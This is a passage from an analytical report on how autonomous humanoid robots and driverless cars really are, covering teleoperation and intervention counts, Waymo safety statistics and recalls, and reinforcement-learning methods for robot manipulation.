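*Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Musk expects to deliver robots to outside companies around the end of 2027, once Tesla has solved problems with the AI, the hands and durability. Musk also promised a video of tasks that are not pre-programmed and criticised rivals for showing scripted routines. Teslarati's *Tesla reveals Optimus Academy, where robots teach themselves* describes the promised tasks as driven by AI, which would rule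 out an operator as well as a script. A video alone wouldn't show how many attempts failed or whether someone stood ready to take over.

### Figure 02 at BMW

Figure's work at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, produced much firmer public numbers, but none on how much people helped the robots. After a trial in 2024, BMW Group described the humanoid Figure 02 as "capable of fully autonomous execution" of two-handed tasks. In February 2025, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, wrote that a "fleet of robots" was performing "end-to-end operations" for the carmaker.

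BMW's spokesperson, Steve Wilson, gave Fortune (2025) a more modest account. The robots worked one at a time. Until some time in March, they practised picking up and placing parts outside production hours, and by April they were doing the same task during live production. Adcock posted a video of this work and wrote that it showed "autonomous robots in production operations".

Figure published the results of the deployment in Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*. Over 11 months, the robots loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts in more than 1,250 hours of running, placing them within 5 millimetres on a fixture for welding. Two robots took part, according to Assembly Magazine (2025). The company set three targets:

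- a cycle of 84 seconds, of which 37 were for loading;
- all three parts placed correctly in more than 99% of cycles per shift;
- no interventions in a shift, where an intervention means that a person has to pause or reset the robot.

Figure did not publish results for any of these targets, and the totals allow only a rough check of the first. At three parts a cycle, 90,000 parts take 30,000 cycles, or one every 150 seconds of running time. That is slower than the target, but the average may include time spent waiting for the production line.

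The totals are also consistent with almost any level of human help. The robots could have handled the same number of parts with no interventions, which was Figure's goal for every shift, or with one an hour, about 1,250 in all. At the average pace, a ten-hour shift had 240 cycles, so a robot could misplace parts in two of them and still exceed the 99% target, though someone might have had to correct each mistake. Figure's definition of an intervention doesn't mention remote steering, so anyone reporting a count would need to say whether it included that.

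BMW says the robot's movements transferred from the laboratory to stable shift work faster than expected. This is plausible because the site differed little from the training conditions. The robot did one task with the same kinds of part and the same fixture, in a body shop that BMW chose partly because it was already highly automated. The pilot also led to safety concepts with "additional barriers and partitions" and to better 5G coverage in the hall, according to BMW Group's *Leipzig debut* (2026). Barriers keep people out of the robot's way, which removes one source of unfamiliar situations. Better 5G coverage could help with monitoring, data transfer or remote control, but BMW doesn't say which it was for.

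Figure has since returned to Spartanburg with its next robot, Figure 03, to place unsorted parts in a trolley in the order the assembly line needs them. This is a harder test because the parts arrive shifted, rotated or partly hidden. Figure's *F.03 Arrives at BMW* presents the work as a demonstration and gives no success rate or intervention count. Torka's press release for BMW, *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, doesn't give them either.

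### 1X's NEO

NEO, a home humanoid made by the Norwegian-American company 1X, is unusual because 1X sells remote operators as a feature. 1X opened pre-orders in October 2025 at $20,000, or $499 a month by subscription. According to the order page, *NEO*, the robot arrives with "basic autonomy" and improves over time. For a chore the robot doesn't know, the owner can book a 1X employee, called an Expert, to "remotely supervise its actions at scheduled times".

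In Expert Mode, the Expert steers the robot's movements through a VR headset, according to *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* on the Czech technology site SMARTmania. That makes the mode full teleoperation or close to it, although the word "supervise" suggests that the policy mostly controls the robot.

A Wall Street Journal tester who tried NEO before its launch saw it do nothing by itself, according to the summary in Particle.news' *1X Opens Preorders for Neo Home Robot*. SMARTmania describes what was probably the same trial, in which a person in a VR headset controlled the robot. NEO took over a minute to fetch a bottle of water from the fridge and two minutes to fold one piece of clothing, and it nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. Since a person made the decisions, the slow pace reflects the limits of the hardware and the remote controls, and a better policy might not fix it. The trial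 doesn't show what NEO's own policy could do, and customers may receive a more capable robot.

1X lists only a few tasks that NEO will do alone from the first day, including opening the door to guests, fetching items and turning off the lights at night, according to The Robot Report. The company's videos also show it carrying a mug to the kitchen, watering a plant and putting dishes away. 1X has initially blocked cooking. In another announcement, 1X claims that NEO can now generate and carry out actions "across countless scenarios". None of these claims comes with a success rate.

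By late 2026, the California factory was producing robots, but there was little evidence of use in homes. In July, Mielnik (2026, *Nagrali wideo o rękach robota. Twórcy 1X NEO mieli dobry powód*) expected NEO to reach American homes at the end of the year, with operators steering it at first. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, written after late September, reports that 1X was still taking pre-orders and describes its delivery dates as plans, not evidence of widespread use. Customers outside the United States will wait until at least 2027.

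### What the missing counts leave open

The table sorts the claims by the kind of evidence behind them.

| Robot and setting | Claim | Evidence for the robot's autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Optimus, October 2024 | Walked alone while people oversaw many interactions | Stated by unnamed insiders |
| Optimus, October 2025 | AI controlled the martial arts | Stated, with a video |
| Figure 02 at BMW | Over 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours | Stated (Figure logged interventions but did not publish the count) |
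| Figure 03 at BMW | Sorts parts into a trolley | Shown in a demonstration |
| NEO at delivery | Basic autonomy | Stated, with some chores on video |
| Helix 2.5 in 30 homes | 56% of whole tasks without a safety intervention | Measured by Figure |

Figure's home trials show that a company can publish such a rate. Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* describes the robot tidying a living room, folding towels and making beds in homes around San Francisco. A buyer still can't tell from the rate how many minutes of help the robot would need per hour.

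Without published intervention counts, nobody outside Figure and BMW can tell whether the pilot saved labour or moved it from loading parts to looking after the robot. Outsiders also cannot tell whether the robot needed less help over time, which matters more for judging progress than the number of parts. Figure, Tesla and 1X cannot be compared either, since one robot might work alone for days and another might need constant watching. The gap between lab and field performance is also unknown without intervention rates from both the company's own site and the customer's.

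If Figure had reported no interventions in 1,250 hours, the 95% upper confidence limit on the true rate would still have been about 3 per 1,250 hours, or one every 417 hours. For a home robot that works two hours a day, that would be about one every seven months. This limit would apply only to loading sheet metal behind barriers.

### Training data or a substitute for ability

Supporters of remote help see it as a way to put useful robots into homes before the policies are ready, because a person can finish a job, such as laundry, that the robot would otherwise leave half done. Each session also records how to do a chore in a real home, and training on these recordings can reduce the help later robots need. 1X uses the sessions to improve its model, and its founder, Bernt Børnich, argues that the company cannot improve the robot without data from buyers' homes.

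Critics argue that 1X is selling a remotely staffed service as a robot. The NESS (2025) quotes the company's claim that NEO "works autonomously by default", but cites early reports suggesting that owners will need an operator for almost any domestic chore, and asks whether NEO is just an expensive domestic helper.

Both views can be right at different stages. If the minutes of help per robot-hour fall steadily as sessions accumulate, the operators are teaching the robot to work without them. If they stay level, the customer is paying for remote labour. If an operator costs $25 an hour, a $499 monthly subscription would pay for about 20 hours of help, with nothing left for the robot itself. At two minutes a garment, a load of 30 garments takes an hour to fold, so the whole fee would cover about 20 loads. 1X could afford this only if most owners rarely booked an Expert or NEO soon learned to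 fold clothes without one.

1X can also fairly say that it has disclosed the operators from the start, unlike Tesla at its 2024 event. Buyers therefore know who does the chores today, but they still have to judge how soon the robot will manage without an operator.

### Privacy in the home

An operator who steers a home robot can see inside the home. NEO's Expert looks through two wide-angle cameras in the robot's head, at about the eye height of an adult. SMARTmania reports that Experts are 1X employees in the United States, that they can connect only when the owner has booked a session and admits them by voice or phone, and that rings of light on the robot's head change colour while an Expert is connected. It also says that 1X promises to blur people in the picture and lets owners mark rooms the robot must not enter.

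These protections have limits. Blurring a face doesn't hide letters on a table or the state of the kitchen, and a robot that may not enter the bathroom can't clean it. The coloured lights warn only people who can see the robot and know what the colours mean, so a visitor may not realise that a remote operator is watching.

Børnich describes the arrangement as a kind of social contract, in which people who buy NEO in 2026 expect to provide data from their homes. 1X says sharing data is optional and the robot works without it. But an owner who refuses might still need an Expert for unfamiliar chores, and the Expert has to see the room to steer the robot, whether or not 1X keeps the recording.

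Stronger privacy can also make remote help less useful when a robot fails. A large shared pool of operators shortens the wait for help, but more strangers may see inside each home. An Expert who needs the owner's permission can't immediately help a robot that gets stuck while the owner is asleep. Owners who don't want strangers looking in can control NEO through a mobile app and a VR headset, but they then have to guide it through the chore themselves.

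## Driverless cars and rare road situations

Driverless taxis have a kind of public record that home and factory robots lack. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes of automated vehicles since 2021, and California has had a similar rule since 2014. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, also publishes how many miles its cars drive without a human driver. Police records show how often human drivers crash in the same cities.

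A Waymo car combines learned networks with detailed maps, costly sensors and features that engineers designed by hand, so it isn't a VLA and its record doesn't test a single learned policy. But Waymo has run the longest public trial of a machine that depends on learned components to act in the physical world.

### Ways to measure the long tail

Most driving is routine. The difficulty comes from the long tail, the many situations that are each rare but together common enough to matter. Researchers and regulators study these situations in five ways, each with a different weakness.

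| Measure | What it counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Crash rate against a human benchmark | Crashes per million miles, compared with human drivers in the same area | Leaves out dangerous mistakes that happen not to cause a crash |
| Disengagements | Times a safety driver takes over from the software during a test | Depends on how cautious the driver is and which roads the company chooses |
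| Incident reports | Crashes that companies must report to regulators | Gives no mileage, so no rate |
| Recalls and investigations | Defects that a company admits or a regulator suspects | Doesn't show how often the car handled the same situation correctly |
| Rare-scenario tests | Share of selected difficult situations that the software handles | Covers only situations that somebody thought to collect |

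Disengagement data is the closest equivalent of the intervention data that humanoid companies rarely publish. It stops being available once a company removes the safety driver, which is when outsiders most want to know how well the car drives.

### Why rare events take so many miles

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death. If its true rate is λ deaths per mile, the chance of such a clean record is about e^(−λn). The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record is the one that makes this chance 5%, so

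λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

This is the rule of three. Zero events in n miles shows, with 95% confidence, that the rate is below about 3/n.

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a RAND Corporation report, applied this reasoning to road deaths. Americans died in crashes at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Dividing 3 by that rate gives the distance driverless cars would have to drive without a death, about 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance, while 10,000 cars would need six weeks, according to *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (Kalra, 2016).

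The 275 million miles are a minimum because the calculation assumes no deaths. With one death, the requirement rises to about 435 million miles, and with two, to about 578 million. Even driverless cars that caused deaths at a fifth of the human rate would have a 45% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles.

Estimating the death rate precisely takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet as safe as human drivers would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, and record about 96 deaths, to estimate its rate to within 20%. By their method, a fleet that was actually 20% safer than human drivers would need about 5 billion miles to demonstrate it. Injuries are easier to study because they are about 70 times as common as deaths. Roughly 4 million miles without an injury would show a rate below the reported human rate.

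Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had added about 50 million in the previous three months, so they probably passed 275 million in early July. Waymo's safety dashboard combines deaths with serious injuries, and the company says it has too few miles for a separate statistical test of deaths.

The benchmark of 1.09 also fits Waymo's driving poorly. It covers every American road and kind of vehicle, whereas Waymo's published comparisons cover city streets. It also counts each death once, however many vehicles were involved, but a driverless fleet's record includes the whole death even if a human-driven car was also in the crash. Waymo illustrates the difference between counting crashes and counting vehicles with national figures for 2022, when the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles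 per million miles, because the average crash involved 1.8 vehicles.

### Waymo's crash figures

Waymo compares its crashes with police records from the counties where it operates. The benchmark covers passenger vehicles and leaves out freeways. It also gives more weight to the districts where Waymo's cars drive most, since dense areas have more crashes per mile. Waymo counts every crash that involves one of its moving cars, whoever was at fault. The expected numbers in the table are calculated from the company's published reductions.

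| Outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Waymo crashes, actual and expected at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | about 3 and 58 |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | about 183 and 1,024 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | about 80 and 437 |

Three serious crashes is a small sample, but the difference is too large to be chance. The 95% interval for three events is about 0.6 to 8.8, far below 58. The count could be slightly low, because Waymo includes a crash here only after a police report confirms a serious injury, and it can't always get the report in time.

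Waymo's improvement over human drivers varies by type of crash. At the human rate, its cars would have had about 404 injury crashes at junctions, but they had 15. They would have had 169 rear-end injury crashes, but they had 88, almost half of all Waymo's injury crashes. A car can avoid running a red light, but it can do much less to avoid being hit from behind.

An earlier version of the analysis, covering 56.7 million miles, appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025. According to Waymo, it found 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians and 82% fewer with cyclists. The latest figures, based on almost five times as many miles, are 93% and 86%.

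### How far the benchmark decides the result

The size of the reduction varies between cities mainly because the human benchmark varies. The table gives injury crashes per million miles.

| Area | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |

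Waymo's rate stays between 0.52 and 0.86, while the human rate is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. Waymo's reduction in San Francisco would be 73% if the human rate there were as low as in Los Angeles.

Waymo also raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to allow for crashes that nobody reports to the police, which NHTSA estimates at 32% of injury crashes. Without this correction, the overall reduction would be about 74%, not 82%. The correction is reasonable, but it relies on a national estimate, and Waymo acknowledges that underreporting may vary by location.

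The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers. For *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS researchers reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and incidents that were not real crashes, and kept the crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes qualified. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers and 81% fewer injury crashes.

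IIHS found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco and a 4% increase in Austin, where the sample was small. The San Francisco figure is far below Waymo's 90%, partly because IIHS counted all police-reportable crashes and Waymo counted only those with injuries. Waymo also gave extra weight to dense districts, which raises the human crash rate and may explain some of the remaining difference.

Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports critics' objection that the average human fleet includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mostly show the value of automatic emergency braking. A study of insurance claims with the reinsurer Swiss Re tested part of this objection. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than all human-driven cars and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021, so the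 age of the human-driven cars explains little of the difference. Waymo's other research compares its software's collision avoidance to that of a sober driver who is watching the hazard. It does not compare their crash rates, because nobody records how many miles people drive in that state.

Other limits are harder to remove. The cars keep to roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). None of the cities has much snow, and the benchmark does not adjust for the time of day. Waymo also combines all its driverless miles since the service began, so the average is a poor measure of any one software release.

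According to Infobae, Phil Koopman, a vehicle-safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that such dashboards can serve as publicity that plays down unusual situations, traffic jams and minor incidents. Injury counts leave these out, and the evidence about them comes from regulators, school districts and video.

### Stopped school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. From September 2025, some Waymo cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early.

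Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, explains the cause. The software has a feature that keeps the car from obstructing priority vehicles, such as public and school buses. This feature caused no such trouble until a release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes judged that the stationary car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and moved the car to clear the path.

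The car was capable of recognising the bus and of stopping, so its failure is more like a robot arm pursuing the wrong goal than one fumbling a grasp. The failure also came from the combination of two components, so testing each alone might not have revealed it.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo sent corrected software to all affected cars between 5 and 17 November and filed a formal recall of 3,067 of them in December. It reported 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. The Austin school district counted 19 violations, including one in which a student was crossing the street, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). School Bus Fleet reports that five of the district's cases came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place. Some of those cars may not yet have received the correction.

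In November 2026, NHTSA opened a second inquiry, covering 2,895 cars, because most of the incidents it had found happened after the correction was complete. The problem therefore continued, but the correction may still have reduced it. The defect had been on the road for about two months before the correction. With two school months before and eight after, a constant monthly number of incidents would put 80% of them after the correction, and the fleet also grew. The share alone therefore can't show how much the rate fell, and NHTSA keeps the total confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes. Waymo says it has received no citations since March 2026.

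Nobody has published how many times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus and waited correctly, so the failure rate is unknown. Human drivers often illegally pass stopped school buses too. In one case in Austin in January 2026, five human drivers passed the same stopped bus as a Waymo car.

### Dark traffic lights, floods and closed lanes

In December 2025, a fire caused a large power cut in San Francisco that knocked out traffic lights. Waymo taxis stopped at the dark junctions, blocking streets. Waymo suspended its service, staff had to collect at least 63 cars by hand, and one emergency vehicle was delayed for 40 minutes, according to Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* (2026), a news summary that doesn't name its source for these numbers. Stopping is normally the safe response when software is uncertain, but here it did harm because many cars stopped at once and emergency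 crews needed the road.

In April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio drove into a flooded section of road. Its software had detected that the water might be too deep, but the car slowed down instead of stopping. In May, Waymo paused service in parts of Georgia and Texas because of flooded streets.

Freeway construction zones have proved the most persistent problem. Head Topics counts at least 13 entries into closed zones in five weeks of April and May 2026. The sequence that followed resembled the school-bus case:

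- In May, Waymo stopped its freeway rides to improve how the cars respond to construction zones.
- In June, it recalled nearly 3,900 cars, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.
- In July, the cars returned to freeways, as Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) reports.
- On 5 November, three Waymo cars drove into an active closure on US Route 101 south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic.
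- On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned driverless Waymos from the state's freeways as an "imminent hazard to public safety".

Waymo then suspended freeway rides in all its markets but continues testing with people behind the wheel, according to *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026). On 19 November, it filed two more recalls. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo had not finished a remedy for it. The other concerns officers directing traffic by hand. It follows a collision in which a Waymo car had obeyed an officer, and something then briefly blocked the officer's view or signals, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

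Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed lanes, but that is weak reassurance about the next case. Even if all 13 entries in the spring were harmless, the chance of injury could be as high as 21% per entry, using the exact version of the rule of three at 95% confidence. These failures don't affect the headline safety figures, because nobody was hurt and Waymo's comparison excludes freeways.

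A January case is harder to classify. A Waymo car hit a child who ran into the road from behind a double-parked SUV near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The child had minor injuries. NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation, noting that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. An attentive human driver might have hit the child too, or might have driven more slowly because of the surroundings.

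### Remote assistance

When a driverless car can't interpret a scene, it sends a question to a person working remotely, who gives a hint while the car continues to drive itself.

Asking a remote agent for help works only if the agent's answer is right. In the Austin case of January 2026, the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the school bus. It then sent an agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The software correction from November could not have prevented the agent's error, although better software might not have needed an agent's answer. It is unknown whether agents contributed to other violations after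 the correction.

Waymo says that an outside audit found its remote assistance in line with industry practice, but its public safety material does not include the rate of requests for help. The best-known figure is from November 2023, when Kyle Vogt, chief executive of Cruise, a competitor owned by General Motors, said that Cruise's cars received remote help 2–4% of the time. At 3%, one agent could serve at most 33 cars, and fewer in practice because requests overlap. Vogt's figure is old, self-reported and limited to one system.

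A power cut is the worst case for a fleet that relies on human agents for help. A fleet of 1,000 cars that needs help 3% of the time keeps about 30 agents busy on average. If every traffic light went dark and a quarter of the cars asked for help at once, there would be 250 requests. A fleet staffed for average demand could therefore have too few agents when one rare situation affects the whole city.

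### Cruise and Tesla

Cruise's most serious failure also began with an unusual event. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car braked but hit her, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after a minor collision but was very dangerous with a person under the car. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

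IIHS identified 50 police-reportable Cruise crashes between 2021 and 2024, against 89 for Waymo. The companies' crash rates can't be compared because Cruise did not publish its driverless mileage.

Tesla's evidence needs separate treatment because most of it concerns Full Self-Driving (Supervised), which owners use in their own cars. The system steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary, so its crash rate describes the software and the driver together. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake every 1,000 miles and the driver corrects 999 out of 1,000. Together they would crash once in a million miles, the same rate as driverless software that made such a mistake only once in a million miles. Without the driver, the supervised software would crash a thousand times as often.

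Tesla compares miles between crashes under its supervised system with those of ordinary American driving. Owners choose when to switch the system on, and Teslas are newer than the average car, so the difference reflects the choice of roads and the age of the vehicle as well as the software. Supervision also has risks, since watching an automated car is monotonous and many drivers trust partial automation too much, according to IIHS. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation of about 2.9 million Teslas after reports that cars using the system had driven through red lights or against the direction of traffic.

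Tesla's taxi service is much smaller than Waymo's. It began in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in each car who could intervene, so its early miles don't count as driverless in Waymo's sense. IIHS reports that only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so public data can't provide a crash rate for other companies or show whether Tesla's robotaxis are better or worse than Waymo's.

### A low crash rate alongside odd failures

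Waymo's figures and the regulators' complaints are compatible, because crash rates mostly reflect common situations. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car meets a confusing lane closure once every 200,000 miles, drives into it 5% of the time, and injures someone in one of every 50 such cases. Over 271 million miles, the fleet would enter about 68 closed lanes and cause one or two injury crashes. It would have avoided about 841 injury crashes elsewhere by obeying traffic lights and constantly watching the road. The one or two crashes would hardly change the average crash rate, but 68 entries into closed lanes would be enough to alarm a regulator.

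Driverless cars' failures in rare situations stand out partly because people find the same situations easy. A CNN analysis in June 2026 found hundreds of reported cases in which robotaxis ran red lights, entered crime scenes or struggled with obstacles that drivers handle by instinct, according to Scripps News' *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*. Waymo called the cases largely isolated. They are a small share of its rides, about 500,000 of which are paid each week, although public reports must also miss many cases.

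Cars that share software also make the same mistakes. Three of them entered the same closure on 5 November, and one software release put the school-bus defect in more than 3,000 cars. Human drivers' mistakes are less closely linked. Shared software lets a company correct every car within two weeks, but a new release can spread a new defect to all of them just as quickly. An average over several years of past releases is therefore limited evidence that a new release is safe.

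A passenger choosing between a Waymo and an ordinary taxi on city streets would care most about average safety, and there the evidence strongly favours Waymo. A road worker inside a freeway closure has more reason to care about how the cars fail there. California's ban addressed that risk and left the city service running.

### Testing rare situations on purpose

Developers don't have to wait for rare situations to occur. They can search recorded drives for difficult moments, rebuild them in simulation or stage them on a closed track, and run new software on them. The results relate to road performance through

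failures per mile = Σ (encounters with a situation per mile × chance of failing in it)

where the sum covers all situations. Selected tests measure the second factor cheaply. If a car meets a stopped school bus once in 20,000 miles, 300 realistic tests without a failure would show that it fails less than 1% of the time. Ordinary driving would need about 6 million miles to supply 300 such encounters. The first factor still has to come from the road, and the sum is too low if it omits a situation that nobody thought to test.

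Waymo has used this approach for deaths, which are too rare to compare on the road. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced each driver with Waymo's software in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

The company's own simulation of fatal human crashes is useful evidence that its software avoids typical human errors, but the choice of cases favours the software. People failed in these situations, so simulating them reveals little about situations that people manage easily and a driverless car does not, such as an unlit traffic light or a row of cones. A fair set of rare scenarios would include both kinds.

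### What carries over to household robots

Driverless cars show that a system with learned parts can do better than people in ordinary use, over hundreds of millions of miles. Several things make driving easier to automate than housework. A car has one main task, which is almost entirely about avoiding contact, whereas a home robot has to touch things to be useful. Traffic law defines many of the failures in advance. Waymo also maps its streets beforehand. It can withdraw from flooded districts or freeways while it works on a fix, whereas a home robot that withdrew from cluttered kitchens would be much less useful.

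There is also much less evidence for home robots than for driverless cars. Figure's test in 30 rented homes had 420 trials, and housework has no equivalent of police crash records of how often people break plates or spill boiling water per hour. By the rule of three, a company would need about 3 million hours without a serious accident to show that a home robot causes fewer than one per million hours. If 10,000 robots each worked two hours a day, this would take about five months, and a major software update during that time would weaken the result.

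Driverless cars' pattern of failure is more likely than their crash rate to carry over to home robots. Waymo's cars continued to have trouble with school buses and closed lanes after the company corrected its software for them, even though it had mapped the roads and the cars had far more practice than any home robot has had. Freezing may be less harmful in a home, since a robot stopped in a hallway rarely delays an ambulance, but it can still be dangerous, for instance if the robot is holding a pan of hot oil.

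## Learning from real-world practice and from deployed fleets

A company that knows where its robots fail can turn the failures into training data. Engineers run the policy, record its attempts, retrain it on the recordings and test it again. If the robot, the task and the room stay the same, a rise in the success rate shows how much the practice helped. The rise doesn't show that the lab-to-field gap has shrunk, because a robot can improve at the site where it practised without improving elsewhere.

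### What demonstrations leave out

Demonstrations rarely show how to recover from a mistake. They also limit performance, since a policy that copies them perfectly will be as hesitant and slow as the teleoperators were.

Recordings of a robot practising include its own mistakes and the situations they lead to. A person who takes over can show how to recover, as in DAgger. If someone also records whether each attempt succeeded, training can compare two movements and favour the better one, even if no teleoperator made it. Physical Intelligence's *π∗0.6* (2025), a company post, compares this to a pupil learning to assemble boxes, who is first shown the technique by a teacher, then has mistakes corrected, and then has to practise.

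*π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind that post, argues that corrections alone are not enough. Taking over from a moving robot disrupts the task, even experts correct inconsistently, and corrections do little to improve overall speed.

### HIL-SERL: reinforcement learning with a person on hand

HIL-SERL, from the University of California, Berkeley, combines corrections with reinforcement learning on the physical robot. Its policy is a small network that learns one task from scratch, apart from a pretrained image-recognition component, so it is not a foundation model. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, describe the procedure:

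1. A person steers the robot for about five minutes to collect roughly 200 examples of the finished task and 1,000 of the unfinished one. A small network learns to tell them apart, and its verdict becomes the reward.
2. The person records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. The robot practises from varied starting positions. When it gets stuck or heads for trouble, the person takes over with a 3D mouse.
4. A computer keeps retraining the policy during practice and regularly sends the robot the new version.

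The person intervenes often at first and hardly at all by the end. The learning relies on a second network, Q(s, a), which estimates the reward that will follow if the robot takes action a in situation s. Training reduces

[ Q(s, a) − ( r + γ Q(s′, a′) ) ]²

where r is the immediate reward, s′ the next situation, a′ the action the policy would choose there, and γ a number slightly below 1. This makes each estimate agree with the one a step later, so credit for a finished task spreads backwards to the movements that led to it. The policy then shifts towards actions with high estimates. Because γ shrinks later rewards, faster solutions score higher. With γ = 0.97, for example, success after 50 steps is worth 0.22 and success after 30 steps is worth 0.40.

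Half of each training batch comes from demonstrations and corrections, and the other half comes from practice recordings, which also include the corrections. The few minutes of human data therefore keep their influence as the robot records more practice.

Luo and colleagues compared HIL-SERL with HG-DAgger, a form of DAgger in which a person decides when to take over. HG-DAgger had the same number of demonstrations and practice episodes and a similar number of corrections, but it only imitated the person's actions. On the last two tasks in the table, where corrections are impractical, the comparison policy instead imitated 50 and 200 demonstrations. HIL-SERL succeeded in all 100 trials on every task.

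| Task | HIL-SERL training, hours | Imitation, success | Imitation, seconds per task | HIL-SERL, seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Fitting a storage drive | 1 | 79% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 | 26% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Clipping a cable | 1.25 | 95% | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| IKEA shelf, first side panel | 2 | 77% | 6.5 | 2.7 |
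| IKEA shelf, second side panel | 1.75 | 79% | 5.0 | 2.4 |
| IKEA shelf, top panel | 1 | 35% | 8.9 | 2.4 |
| Car dashboard, two arms | 2 | 41% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Passing an object between arms | 2.5 | 79% | 16.1 | 13.6 |
| Fitting a timing belt, two arms | 6 | 2% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8% | – | – |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 | 46% | 3.9 | 3.8 |

There were no failures in 1,200 trials, so the average failure rate under these conditions is probably below 0.25%. Few other results on physical robots are this strong. When the team chained the three shelf policies, allowing each up to two attempts, the robot built the whole shelf in all 10 trials, compared with 1 out of 10 for imitation.

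The table compares imitation with learning from outcomes, given about the same amount of human help, not one policy before and after practice. Luo and colleagues also removed parts of the method on three tasks. Without any demonstrations or corrections, the robot never succeeded. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, it flipped the object every time, inserted the memory card 48% of the time and never assembled the dashboard. More demonstrations didn't improve imitation on the flipping task, where a policy trained on 20 demonstrations succeeded in 47% of trials and one trained on 200 succeeded in 46%.

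To explain the reliability, the team mapped where the gripper went while inserting the memory card. During training, its positions gradually formed a funnel that narrowed towards the slot. The policy had practised returning to its usual path from many points around it, which clean demonstrations don't show. The imitation policy's positions were more spread out.

Success rates recorded during training can be misleading because a person may have rescued some of the runs. *ReF-HIL* (2026), a later method that uses HIL-SERL as a baseline, therefore scored the final versions in its component tests separately, with nobody intervening.

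### RECAP: labelling actions by whether they helped

Amin and colleagues apply the same idea to a full VLA. Their method, RECAP, updates the policy in rounds rather than while the robot moves, which is easier with a network of nearly 5 billion parameters. The resulting model, π∗0.6, is a version of Physical Intelligence's π0.6.

In each round, the robot attempts the task several hundred times. People judge whether each attempt succeeded, and sometimes an operator takes over to correct a mistake. The engineers then train a value function, a smaller network that predicts from the camera images and the instruction how many steps remain until success. Failed attempts are treated as a very large number of steps from success.

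The value function makes it possible to score individual movements. With V for the predicted value (the number of remaining steps with a minus sign), the advantage of an action at time t is

A = V(50 steps later) − 50 − V(now)

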